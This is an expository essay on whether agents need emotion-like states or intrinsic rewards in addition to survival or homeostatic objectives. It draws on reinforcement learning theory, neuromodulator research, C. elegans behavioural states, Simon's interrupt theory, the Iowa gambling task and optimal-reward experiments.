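The result depends on discounting. Suppose an agent starts with a drive of 5 and can return to its set points by two routes. On the first, its drive falls to 1, stays there for a step and then falls to 0. On the second, its drive rises to 9, stays there for a step and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both routes give a total reward of 5, because any reward lost when the drive rises is regained when it falls. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first route gives 4.81 and the second, more dangerous route gives 3.29. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

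The proof covers paths that end at the set points, and the quantity minimised is deviation, which isn't quite the same as the risk of death. A robot with a full battery and cool motors has a drive of zero even if it is parked under a loose ceiling. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, cite an argument that the drive's shape is compatible with how an animal's chance of survival varies with its internal state. That would make minimising deviation more like minimising the risk of death, but only for dangers reflected in the internal state.

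Keramati and Gutkin's theory explains behaviour that a simple thermostat couldn't produce. In a 1980 experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always got the same signal beforehand. Their temperature dropped well below normal on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without the ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same because its reward for each action covered the following 24 hours. Warming up early moved its temperature away from the set point for a while but reduced the total deviation.

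An agent that maximises homeostatic reward over a longer period will move away from its set points whenever doing so prevents a larger deviation later, unlike the robot in Gros's argument, which stays beside its charging station.

### When survival is a reason to explore

By the same arithmetic, the small robot may enter the unexplored room. Suppose going in raises its drive by 2 for one step, but it is sure to find a second charging station, which lowers its drive by 0.1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later reductions add up to 0.9, which is less than 2, so the robot stays where it is. With a factor of 0.99 they add up to 9.9, and it goes in. The break-even factor is about 0.95. The robot has to discount the future for the proof to hold, but if it discounts too steeply it will never explore.

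Survival can also be the objective directly, with no set points. Imagine an animal in autumn with a lean season ahead. If it stays in its home range, it has a 0.90 chance of living until spring. If it searches the surrounding hills, it has a 0.4 chance of finding a food source that makes survival certain, and if it finds nothing it returns home with the same 0.90 chance as before. The search itself may kill it, so its overall chance of survival if it searches is

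(1 − risk of death) × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.90) = (1 − risk of death) × 0.94

When the animal is well fed, searching carries a 1 per cent risk and gives it a 0.931 chance of survival. Staying at home gives it 0.90, so it explores. When it is hungry and weak, the risk of searching rises to 20 per cent and its chance of survival falls to 0.752, so it stays at home. It switches at a risk of about 4.3 per cent. The animal explores when it is safe and stops when it is in danger, solely by maximising its chance of surviving until spring. It does so without the emotional control that Gros thought had to take over once immediate survival was secure.

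The objective also determines when the animal should give up. Each failed search makes another success less likely, and once the chance of finding food drops below about 9 per cent, even a well-fed animal does better to stay at home. Hunger does not always make the animal cautious. If it were so short of food that staying at home gave it only a 50 per cent chance of survival, it would go out to search despite a 20 per cent risk of death, because searching would raise its overall chance of survival to 56 per cent.

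By contrast, an animal that considers only its present survival stays at home to avoid a 1 per cent risk of dying today, no matter how well fed it is or how bad the winter will be.

Gros's conclusion holds only for an agent that maximises its survival now. An agent that plans as far ahead as the lean season has a reason to explore even when nothing threatens it today. If staying at home guaranteed survival for as far ahead as the agent planned, it would have no reason to explore, but staying would not set back its objective either. Gros can call that a waste of opportunities only by appealing to some goal other than survival.

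### What the animal would have to know

The example doesn't refute Gros's point about how demanding the calculation is, because the animal in it already has every number it needs. A real animal doesn't know that its chance of finding food is 0.4.

Silver and colleagues treat limits on computing as part of the problem. Their agent has limited memory, and the lion keeps attacking while the agent thinks. An agent does well under those conditions if its quick decisions earn a lot of reward, however it makes them. That is a sensible definition of success, but it doesn't establish whether the best quick method would include emotion-like states.

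An agent that doesn't know the true probabilities can settle permanently on the wrong choice. Suppose the true chance of finding food is 0.4 but the well-fed animal believes it is 0.05. It estimates its chance of survival at 0.896 if it searches and 0.90 if it stays, so it stays and never finds out that it was wrong. Bowling and colleagues cite work by Sunehag and Hutter showing that agents that simply maximise expected value can do strictly worse than agents that are optimistic about what they haven't tried. An optimistic animal would treat the hills as promising until it had searched them.

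Gros might say that this is what curiosity is for. But a single setting in the agent's estimates can make it optimistic about unvisited places, and that isn't enough to count as an emotion-like state.

An agent can also get its estimates from past experience of similar problems. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents on slot-machine choices and small grid worlds only to collect reward, with no bonus for trying new things. The agents still learned to seek information when the tasks had recurring patterns and the agents could remember what had happened. Rentschler and Roberts had expected that the agents would also need a long horizon, but removing it didn't always stop them from exploring. The researchers attribute this to an effect resembling Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a guess at random from what it believes possible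 and acts as if the guess were true. The agent therefore occasionally tries options it is unsure about.

These agents could fail repeatedly in training and keep learning. For an animal in the hills, natural selection would have to take the place of this training, with the failures spread over many ancestors.

Keramati and Gutkin tried to show that a single agent can learn about danger without dying of it. They simulated 100,000 agents that started with no knowledge, 30 units from their set point, and could move one unit up or down at every step. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units from the set point. An agent choosing at random rarely goes far in one direction, and when it returns to a level, it has already learned something about which way is worse. This works because every step is small and reversible, so it doesn't help when a single choice can be fatal, such as eating a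 poisonous mushroom. The simulation also does little to explain curiosity, since the agents begin by wandering at random and end up clustered around the set point.

An agent that aims to survive has a reason to explore, but it may still be unable to work out when and where. Emotion-like states may therefore be useful to bounded agents, even if they aren't necessary.

### Several needs and one number

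Everything so far assumes that a single number can stand for all of an agent's needs. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, argue that needs can't be added together to produce such a number. In their example, an animal in a burning building is at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If the two needs were interchangeable, its "total need" would be 16 out of 20, and it could reduce that total by avoiding the flames and ignoring its need for air. It would then suffocate. They conclude that an agent has to treat each need as a separate category.

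This is a good argument against a plain sum, but Keramati and Gutkin's drive isn't one. Suppose the animal has two needs of 8 points each and can reduce them by 8 points altogether. If it uses all 8 on cooling down, its straight-line drive is 8. If it uses 4 on each need, its drive is about 5.7. It attends to both because that leaves the lower drive.

A non-linear drive also makes the value of meeting one need depend on the others. For an animal 4 units short of water, drinking 2 units gives a reward of 2.00 if it isn't hungry, 1.39 if it is 3 units short of energy and 0.89 if it is 6 units short. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which real animals behaved similarly. For instance, hunger suppressed sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

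Silver and colleagues had written that a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the related objection that fixed weights can't select every sensible compromise. Say a delivery robot has three plans. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme plans scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so the robot never picks the compromise, even if its owner would prefer it. The robot would pick it if plans were instead ranked by their distance from a perfect 10 for both, which is also a single number. That distance is about 8.5 for the compromise and 10 for each extreme.

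Hard limits are more difficult to handle. Suppose suffocation kills at 9 out of 10, and the animal in the fire has two exits. The first would cool it completely but raise its suffocation to 9, which leaves a drive of 9. The second would leave overheating at 8 and lower suffocation to 5, which leaves a drive of about 9.4. The animal takes the first exit because its drive is lower there, and it suffocates. Raising n from 2 to 4 gives the largest deviation more weight, so the animal chooses the second exit and survives. But for any fixed value of n, there is some pair of exits for which the animal would still choose the fatal one.

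Using the chance of survival as the objective avoids this. If the animal has a 0.9 chance of surviving the heat and a 0.1 chance of surviving the smoke, and the two dangers are independent, its overall chance is 0.09. Removing the heat raises that only to 0.10, whereas raising its chance of surviving the smoke to 0.9 gives 0.81. No gain on one need can make up for certain death from another, because the product is still zero.

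In a footnote, Solms and colleagues concede the main point, which is that an agent must ultimately have a single criterion for choosing between courses of action. Their agent uses expected free energy, a quantity from active inference. They add that it calculates this quantity from a model that keeps the needs distinct. Keramati and Gutkin's agent also records each need separately and combines them only to calculate the drive. Both agents therefore end up with one number, though the two groups disagree about the formula.

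Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share a signal, because pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But this difference in urgency doesn't require separate signals. An agent that adds up its deviations over time will deal with a burn first, because every second of delay adds a lot to the total, and put off lunch, because an hour's delay adds little.

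Their point about learning is stronger. A robot that records only its total reward can't later separate what came from charging from what came from cooling down. If its motors start to run hotter, it has to relearn which places are good. A robot that kept separate records could change its behaviour almost at once, which is one reason some researchers give each need its own learner. This advantage comes from keeping more information and doesn't require emotion.

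### Goals that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested Sutton's hypothesis more directly in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They proved that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward depends only on the current situation and what the agent does in it. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

A smaller case shows why. A robot visits two rooms in turn and must turn left in one and right in the other, but it doesn't matter which. The correct patterns are left-right and right-left, and the incorrect ones are left-left and right-right. Each pair of patterns includes one left turn and one right turn in each room. The reward for a turn can't depend on what the robot did in the other room, so the two pairs have the same total reward. If both correct patterns earn the maximum, both incorrect ones must earn it too.

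Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable behaviours at random in small artificial worlds, 200 at a time, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also found an efficient way to check whether a given task has a matching reward. The problem often goes away if the agent has a memory. Once the robot's situation includes which way it turned in the first room, it is easy to write a reward for turning the other way in the second. Bowling and colleagues mention follow-up work that solves cases like the two-room one this way.

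Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They showed that a reward of the standard kind exists if and only if a person's goals meet five conditions. First, the person must rank any two prospects or count them as equally good. Second, the rankings must not go round in a circle. Third, if the person prefers A to B, they must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. Fourth, if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C must be exactly as good as B. Fifth, putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but the factor by which it shrinks must depend only on that event.

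Safety limits can break the rule about coin tosses. Suppose an owner wants as much work as possible from a robot, as long as the risk of a breakdown stays at or below 5 per cent. Plan A does 5 hours of work at a 4 per cent risk, and plan B does 10 hours at 8 per cent. The owner prefers A, because B is over the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the plan or stands idle for the day, which carries no risk. The toss with A gives an average of 2.5 hours of work at a 2 per cent risk, and the toss with B gives 5 hours at 4 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers the toss with B, and no single reward can reproduce both preferences.

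*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that stating a goal as a reward, as the hypothesis requires, also assumes that the goal's parts are comparable and share a common measure. People who think that justice and mercy can't be traded off against each other would reject that assumption.

These results refute the claim that a reward can express every goal, but they barely weaken the argument from survival. A reward of 1 for being alive in spring and 0 for being dead expresses the autumn animal's goal exactly. The owner's limit on breakdowns isn't a reward, but it is still a clear objective, and the minimum battery level in Notomista and Egerstedt's controller is a similar one. Gros's opponents can give up the reward hypothesis and still hold that a stated objective is enough.

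### Curiosity as an added reward

The researchers who developed the survival version don't claim that it covers every motive. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin wrote that their theory applies only to rewards tied to a regulated bodily variable, and they left social rewards and the appeal of novelty for later work. In 2025 Yoshida and colleagues suggested improving exploration by using rewards for visiting unexplored states or for meeting something the agent failed to predict, which they describe as "complementary" to homeostatic rewards.

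An agent with several needs faces a harder version of the choice between exploring and exploiting, because it may have to do both at once. An animal that has found water but no food must keep going back to drink while it searches elsewhere for food. In principle, an agent that optimised over a long enough horizon would handle this, but in practice a curiosity reward helps by giving the agent something to learn from long before it finds any food.

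An agent that is also rewarded for novelty no longer optimises for survival alone. It still has an explicit objective, and none of its states has to be emotion-like, since the bonus can raise the value of one trip without changing how the agent perceives or learns. But a bonus can work against survival. Keramati and Gutkin modelled very tasty food by adding a fixed amount to the reward for eating it, regardless of need. Their simulated agent ate past its set point and then kept its internal state at the higher level.

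A fixed bonus for exploring would pull the small robot off its set point in the same way. Suppose its drive is the square of its charge deficit, each trip uses 1 unit of charge, and it judges one trip at a time. From its set point, with a bonus of 4 per trip, it makes two trips and stops, because a third would raise its drive by 5, more than the bonus. With a bonus of 40, it would continue until it was 20 units below its set point, which might be more than its battery holds.

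## What brains show about global states

If a bonus for exploring makes the small robot run its battery flat, a designer can reduce the bonus, but the best size depends on the building and the battery. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), the neuroscientist Kenji Doya argued that most learning robots of the time worked only in laboratories because a human expert had to tune settings like this by trial and error. Since even very simple animals manage without an expert, Doya inferred that brains adjust their own learning settings, which he called metalearning, and he proposed that emotion is the system that does it.

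If he is right, animals choose what to do partly through broad, lasting states. Gros relied on the same premise when he based emotional control on neuromodulators. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* (Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues, 2022) points out that hunger makes foraging more attractive and play less so. The premise is easy to accept in that case, but it needs more evidence as a general account of how brains select behaviour.

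### Four settings and four chemicals

The cells that make neuromodulators sit in a few small areas deep in the brain, but their fibres reach most of it, so they could send the same setting to many circuits at once. In his full proposal, published in 2002, Doya argued that each of four neuromodulators has one job in reinforcement learning. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, summarises the proposal and later evidence.

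Dopamine carries the reward-prediction error, which is the gap between the reward an agent expected and what it got. If a robot expects a visit to the charging station to be worth 3 and it turns out to be worth 5, the error is 2. Acetylcholine sets the learning rate, the share of the error that is added to the old estimate. With a rate of 0.1 the robot's estimate rises to 3.2, and with a rate of 0.5 it rises to 4. Serotonin sets the discount factor, which determines how far ahead the agent looks for rewards. Noradrenaline sets how random the agent's choices are.

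Randomness has the most direct effect on exploration. Doya used a standard rule, now usually called softmax, which turns the values of the options into probabilities. For two options, A and B, the chance of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The setting β is the inverse temperature. When β is high, the agent nearly always takes the better option, and when β is zero, it is equally likely to take either option. Suppose the robot values charging at 3 and the unexplored room at 2. On its way to charge, it also has to choose between its usual route, worth 1.2, and a less familiar one, worth 1.0.

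| β | Chance of entering the room | Chance of taking the less familiar route |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 1 | 27% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 49% |

The values are the same in every row. Lowering one number moves the robot from exploiting to exploring in both decisions at once, which is the pattern Anderson and Adolphs's acid test is meant to detect.

A broadcast setting is also crude. If the robot choosing between charging and the room could also drive down a staircase, which it values at −5, it would do so about once in 4,000 decisions with β at 1 and about once in 10 with β at 0.2. The optimism about untried options described in the last section would send the robot into the room without making it any more likely to take the stairs.

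Metalearning is also compatible with an explicit objective. The OIST chapter gives simple rules for choosing some of the settings. If a goal is about n steps away, the discount factor should be about 1 − 1/n, which is 0.95 for a goal 20 steps away. The learning rate should be about 1/N to average over roughly the last N outcomes. Doya and a colleague also used reinforcement learning to tune the settings. An agent could therefore adjust its horizon and randomness to get more reward, so Gros's opponents could accept the whole proposal.

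Later experiments support parts of Doya's mapping. Serotonin neurons in rats fire more while the animals wait for food or water, and several laboratories found that activating serotonin neurons with light makes animals more willing to work or wait for a delayed reward. But the same neurons matter when an animal has to reverse a learned choice, and a 2021 model links them to the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* describes a growing literature that connects the learning rate with dopamine and noradrenaline instead. Noradrenaline seems to favour the best option when it acts in short bursts and exploration when its activity is steady. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) offered a rival account of serotonin from the start, treating it as dopamine's opponent in learning about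 reward and punishment.

The idea that each setting has its own chemical is probably too simple. There is much better evidence for the broader claim that neuromodulators can hold an animal in one mode of behaviour, and the clearest experiments were done on worms.

### A worm with two modes

The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and eats bacteria. On a lawn of bacteria, it alternates between roaming, when it moves fast and seldom turns, and dwelling, when it moves slowly and turns often within a small area. It finds new food by roaming and uses the food at hand while dwelling. *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior* (Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay, 2009) showed that the amount of food around the worm largely determines how it divides its time between the two.

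*Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States* (Flavell, Pokala and colleagues, 2013) looked for the chemicals involved by testing 57 mutant strains, each lacking one component that neurons use to communicate. The researchers left single worms on a lawn for 16 hours and counted how many of 86 grid squares each one entered. Worms without a particular serotonin receptor explored more than normal worms, while those without the receptor for PDF, a small protein that acts as a neuromodulator, explored less.

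The team then filmed 350 normal worms, as well as mutants, for 90 minutes at a time. Normal worms' dwelling spells lasted about 8 minutes on average. About 85 per cent of their roaming spells were of a short type that averaged 75 seconds, and the rest averaged nearly 9 minutes. These averages imply that a normal worm roams for a little under a quarter of its time. In mutants without the serotonin receptor, 69 per cent of dwelling spells were of a type that lasted only about a minute. That change alone would raise the share of time spent roaming to about 41 per cent, and the mutants' roaming spells were also longer. A worm can therefore divide its time differently just by changing how long each state lasts.

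Mutants show that a chemical matters, but they have lived without it since birth and may have developed differently. Flavell and colleagues addressed this by engineering worms whose neurons responded to light. One minute of light on the serotonin neurons made 70 per cent of roaming worms start dwelling, compared with 19 per cent of ordinary worms under the same light. After the experimenters switched the neurons off, the worms kept dwelling for about as long as they do naturally. One minute of light that imitated a PDF signal made 77 per cent of dwelling worms start to roam, compared with 11 per cent of controls.

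This is good causal evidence for lasting states, which the two chemicals can start and sustain. But worms that lacked the receptors for both still switched between roaming and dwelling, spending a short time in each.

Later work explains why the states last. Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, recorded ten types of neuron in freely moving worms. The neurons that promote roaming and a serotonin neuron active during dwelling suppress each other, so whichever side is active tends to stay active. In worms without the PDF receptor, both sides were often active together, and the worms frequently moved at speeds between roaming and dwelling. Prescott and colleagues' robot mixed its actions in a similar way when its dopamine setting was too high.

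Ji and colleagues also found that a worm's state changes how it responds to the same signal. When they activated a neuron that processes food odours, roaming worms slowed down within seconds, while dwelling worms gradually sped up.

Roaming and dwelling have some features of an emotion-like state. They persist, and many things influence them, including food quality, smells, earlier hunger and unpleasant stimulation. But the worm switches abruptly between the two modes rather than changing gradually, and these experiments didn't test whether its state changes how it learns. Flavell and colleagues say only that the mechanisms might have something in common with those of emotion.

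A chemical's effect can also depend on which neurons release it. According to *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions*, serotonin from one type of neuron in the worm promotes dwelling and serotonin from another promotes roaming, because the two act through different receptors. Giving a robot a single "serotonin level" would therefore oversimplify the worm's system, because it wouldn't distinguish between these sources.

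It is also unclear how much the worm gains from lasting states. Flavell and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mutants without the serotonin receptor ate as efficiently as normal worms. In their own experiments, food was spread evenly across the lawn, so a worm that left a spot too early lost little. A fair test would put both kinds of worm among scattered patches of food and count their offspring. Even if the mutants did badly, a controller without lasting states might do well by comparing the food nearby with the average for the area.

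### Emotion as an interrupt

A state that lasts for minutes is little help against a sudden threat. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon proposed that emotion deals with such threats. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer models of thought had no feelings and pursued one goal at a time, whereas people have many motives at once.

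Simon assumed that the mind can attend to only a few things at once. It can still serve many goals by queuing them and leaving each one when it is reached, the result is good enough, time runs out or every method has failed. It can also give each goal a fixed turn. Simon stated that none of this needs a special mechanism for emotion, so his theory, the best-known account of emotion as a control device, does not support the idea that an agent needs emotions just to divide its time.

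The queue fails when something can't wait. Suppose the robot has 30 minutes of charge left and is in the middle of a mapping job that will take another 40. If charging has to wait its turn, the battery runs flat. The robot can avoid this by scheduling charging earlier, but it can't schedule a response to a shelf that suddenly starts to fall. It needs a process that monitors for urgent events while it works and can interrupt the job. Simon identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion, and he thought sudden noises, bodily needs and anxious memories could all trigger it.

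This argument comes close to proving that an agent with limited attention in an unpredictable world needs interrupts, but it doesn't show that the agent needs emotion-like global states. A bumper switch that stops a robot's motors is an interrupt, and it doesn't change how the robot perceives or learns afterwards. An agent that reconsidered all its options many times a second might not even need a separate interrupt.

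Simon also expected learning to reduce the need for interruption. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a practised one can talk and steer at the same time. In his theory, emotion is strongest where an agent is least prepared, so it is most useful to bounded agents in unfamiliar surroundings.

Simon noted that if an intense stimulus persists, it may keep interrupting the response that would deal with it. If the robot's overheating alarm sounds every 10 seconds, planning a route to somewhere cool takes 15 seconds, and every alarm makes the robot start planning again, it will never move. To someone watching, it would seem to be in a panic that affected everything it did.

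Cases like this support Sloman's objection that emotional states can be mere side effects of interrupt mechanisms. He compares many emotions to thrashing, which happens when a computer runs so many programs at once that it spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. Thrashing is an unintended by-product of a useful ability, sharing memory between programs. Similarly, Sloman thinks states such as grief, in which a person's attention keeps returning to a loss, come from mechanisms that exist for other reasons.

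If Sloman is right, finding an emotion-like state in a capable agent doesn't show that the state helps it. To test that, an engineer has to remove the state, keep the mechanism that produces it and see whether the agent does worse. The panicking robot would do better if it ignored repeated alarms until it had finished its plan. Sloman's objection is convincing for emotions that disrupt behaviour, but less so for the worm's dwelling state, which has its own chemical signals and receptors and looks much more like a working part.

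### Patients who know better

The most famous human evidence comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Damasio and his colleagues studied patients whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired, and who made poor decisions. In his somatic marker hypothesis, Damasio proposed that when a healthy person considers an option, the body reacts in a way that reflects how similar choices turned out before. This reaction marks the option as good or bad, and he argued that the patients made poor decisions because they had lost that signal.

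His group tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. Over ten cards, a $100 deck pays $1,000 and has $1,250 in penalties, while a $50 deck pays $500 and has $250 in penalties. The players know none of this in advance.

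In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) describe measuring how much players' skin sweated. Healthy players started to sweat before drawing from the bad decks, and began to prefer the good ones, while they still couldn't say which decks were good. The patients sweated after winning or losing but not before drawing, and they kept choosing badly. Several of them worked out which decks were bad and still drew from them.

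Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players knew so little. The original experimenters had asked broad questions, such as what players could tell them about the game. Maia and McClelland put the same questions to 20 students, and asked another 20 to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. At every check, starting after 20 cards, most of the second group could identify one of the decks that had paid best so far. They named a good deck more reliably than they chose one. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain healthy players' choices without an unconscious bodily signal.

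Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis doesn't depend on the signal being unconscious, and that the patients are better evidence for it. They have a point, since Maia and McClelland tested only healthy students and didn't measure sweating. A patient who knows which deck is bad and draws from it anyway is missing something besides knowledge.

The patients may have trouble unlearning a preference, rather than lacking an emotion. The bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them, and some patients with this damage find that hard in simpler tasks too. Bechara and colleagues answer that the signal to stop is itself emotional. That makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because any successful change of mind would then count as involving emotion.

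They also cite a modelling study in which the patients' latest result influenced them more than their whole record did. Suppose one card in ten from a $100 deck carries a penalty of $1,250. A player who judges by the last card sees a gain of $100 nine times out of ten, while one who averages over ten cards sees a loss of $25 per card. In Doya's terms, the first player's learning rate is too high. An engineer could fix this by changing one setting, without giving the player any bodily reactions.

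Bechara and colleagues add that in certain tasks these patients make better decisions than healthy people. So even in humans, emotional signals improve some decisions and worsen others.

Damasio's recent claims are mostly about consciousness. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he says he has grown more confident that consciousness comes from homeostatic feelings, which reflect the state of the body. His main evidence is that damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the body, ends consciousness in a way that damage to the cortex doesn't. If that is true, a machine without a living body may never feel anything, but that wouldn't mean it chooses badly.

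### The man who couldn't choose his socks

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder recalls reading about a patient of this kind, a man who stopped feeling any emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man spoke well and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions are something like a value function. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong without playing to the end, and emotions might give people the same kind of early warning.

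Sutskever doesn't name the patient. The story resembles that of Elliot, whom Damasio described in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, although Elliot's damage came from a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. The gambling studies support a weaker version of the story. Those patients did react to wins and losses, so they hadn't lost all emotion, and the game measured bad choices rather than hours of indecision. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the injury may have damaged the man's thinking as well as his emotions, so his indecision may not show what emotions do.

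Even if a patient had lost only emotion, the case would show only that human brains rely on it. Sutskever doesn't claim that machines must rely on it too. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but says that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly.

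## Experiments that search for the best internal reward

If emotions mainly save time, as Sutskever suggests, an agent with a short life should do better when something besides its ultimate goal guides it. Researchers can test this by giving copies of the same learner thousands of different internal rewards to maximise, then scoring every copy on the same outside measure, such as how much food it eats in its life. If the copy rewarded only for eating scores highest, an agent does best by pursuing what it is judged on.

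Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the winner the optimal reward. It is the reward r that maximises

E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens in one life of a learner that uses r, F(h) is how successful that life was, and E is the average over the environments the learner might be born into. In nature, evolution does the searching and F is reproductive success. Gros's distinction between why a motive evolved and what it makes an animal want is the same as the distinction between F and r.

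The candidates include a reward given only for success, so the best candidate is certain to do at least as well as that one. The experiments can only show how much better the best candidate does, and why.

### A taste for water and boxes

Singh and colleagues' first world is a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to its score. Drinking adds nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

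The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave −0.05 for each step when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst separately from hunger. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst. An extra penalty of about 0.04 for thirst worked best, and rewards that made drinking much more attractive left the agent too little time to eat.

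An agent rewarded only for food could work out that water matters, because drinking makes eating possible. But it would have to learn this again in every life, whereas an agent with the thirst penalty only has to learn where the water is.

The second world replaces the food and water with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it during that step. The box is then open and has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The researchers tried 54,000 rewards, which depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

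In one version, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its score. These are the best rewards for the second version:

| Situation | Best reward of all | Best food-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
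| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward encourages the agent to open boxes before there is any food in them. A hungry agent gets 0.04 more on steps when a box is half-open than on other steps, so it learns to find the boxes and run back and forth opening them. When food appears at step 10,000, the agent has already learned to open boxes, so it starts eating at nearly its full rate. With the food-only reward, the agent gets −0.01 on every step of the first half whatever it does, so it has to learn about boxes after the food arrives. Even then, it tends to wait beside one box instead of using both.

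Some of the improvement in these worlds comes from optimism about untried options, which also helped the autumn animal and doesn't depend on water or boxes. Food-only rewards that gave a small negative number for being hungry did much better than those that gave 0. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the learner's estimates all start near zero, so a small penalty makes everything it has tried look worse than everything it hasn't. The best reward still did better than the food-only reward with this penalty.

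The box world has only six possible layouts, and the search used all of them. The winning reward therefore works well for new box positions, but the experiment doesn't test it in a different kind of world. The search also drew on the lives of thousands of earlier agents, which showed that food would eventually appear in the boxes. An agent with a built-in reward for opening boxes benefits from this information, which no single agent had.

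Animals seem to have inherited an urge to explore. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach such places. Children also start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food.

### How an agent that wants only food goes hungry

The follow-up study, published a year later, produced the most extreme result. An agent lives on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square.

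Singh and colleagues gave the agent a reward for eating and a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c for each move, where c is the number of steps since the agent last made that move from that square. A move it last made two steps ago earns 0.5, and one it last made 100 steps ago earns 0.99. They then used the search to set the weight of each part of the reward.

Over lives of 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random and 408.7 for an agent with the best reward. The best reward gave the recency bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147.

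The food-only agent failed because its model of the world was wrong. It treated what it could see as the full state of the world, so it predicted food wherever it had found food before. But the next worm could be in any corridor except the one where the agent had just eaten. The recency bonus drove the agent out of that corridor and through the others in turn.

This is good evidence for Gros's view that an agent can fail at survival by pursuing nothing else. It is weaker evidence against explicit objectives, because the food-only agent did far worse than chance. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested a stronger food-only agent, which kept track of the corridors it had checked. Curiosity, in the form of the recency bonus, made up for most of what the forgetful agent lacked, but the agent with memory did better. In much longer runs, it ate a worm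 about every 9 steps, compared with every 13 for the agent with the bonus.

### Making up for an agent's limits

Sorg and colleagues argue that the agent's limits explain the whole gap between the best internal reward and the outside measure of success. They tested this by making the worm visible and varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. An agent that plans four steps ahead can't tell which way to go if the worm is six steps away, because none of the plans it can consider reaches the worm. A recency bonus makes it search the corridors methodically until the worm is within range.

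At a planning depth of zero, the agent moved at random, so neither reward helped. At a depth of eight, it could always foresee its next meal and behaved perfectly with the food-only reward. At depths between these, the best internal reward improved the agent's results, in some cases by at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

The benefit disappears when the agent has enough resources, as one would expect if emotion-like states are useful only to bounded agents. But faster planning doesn't remove other limits. The agent that couldn't see the worm already had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, and it still went hungry without the bonus.

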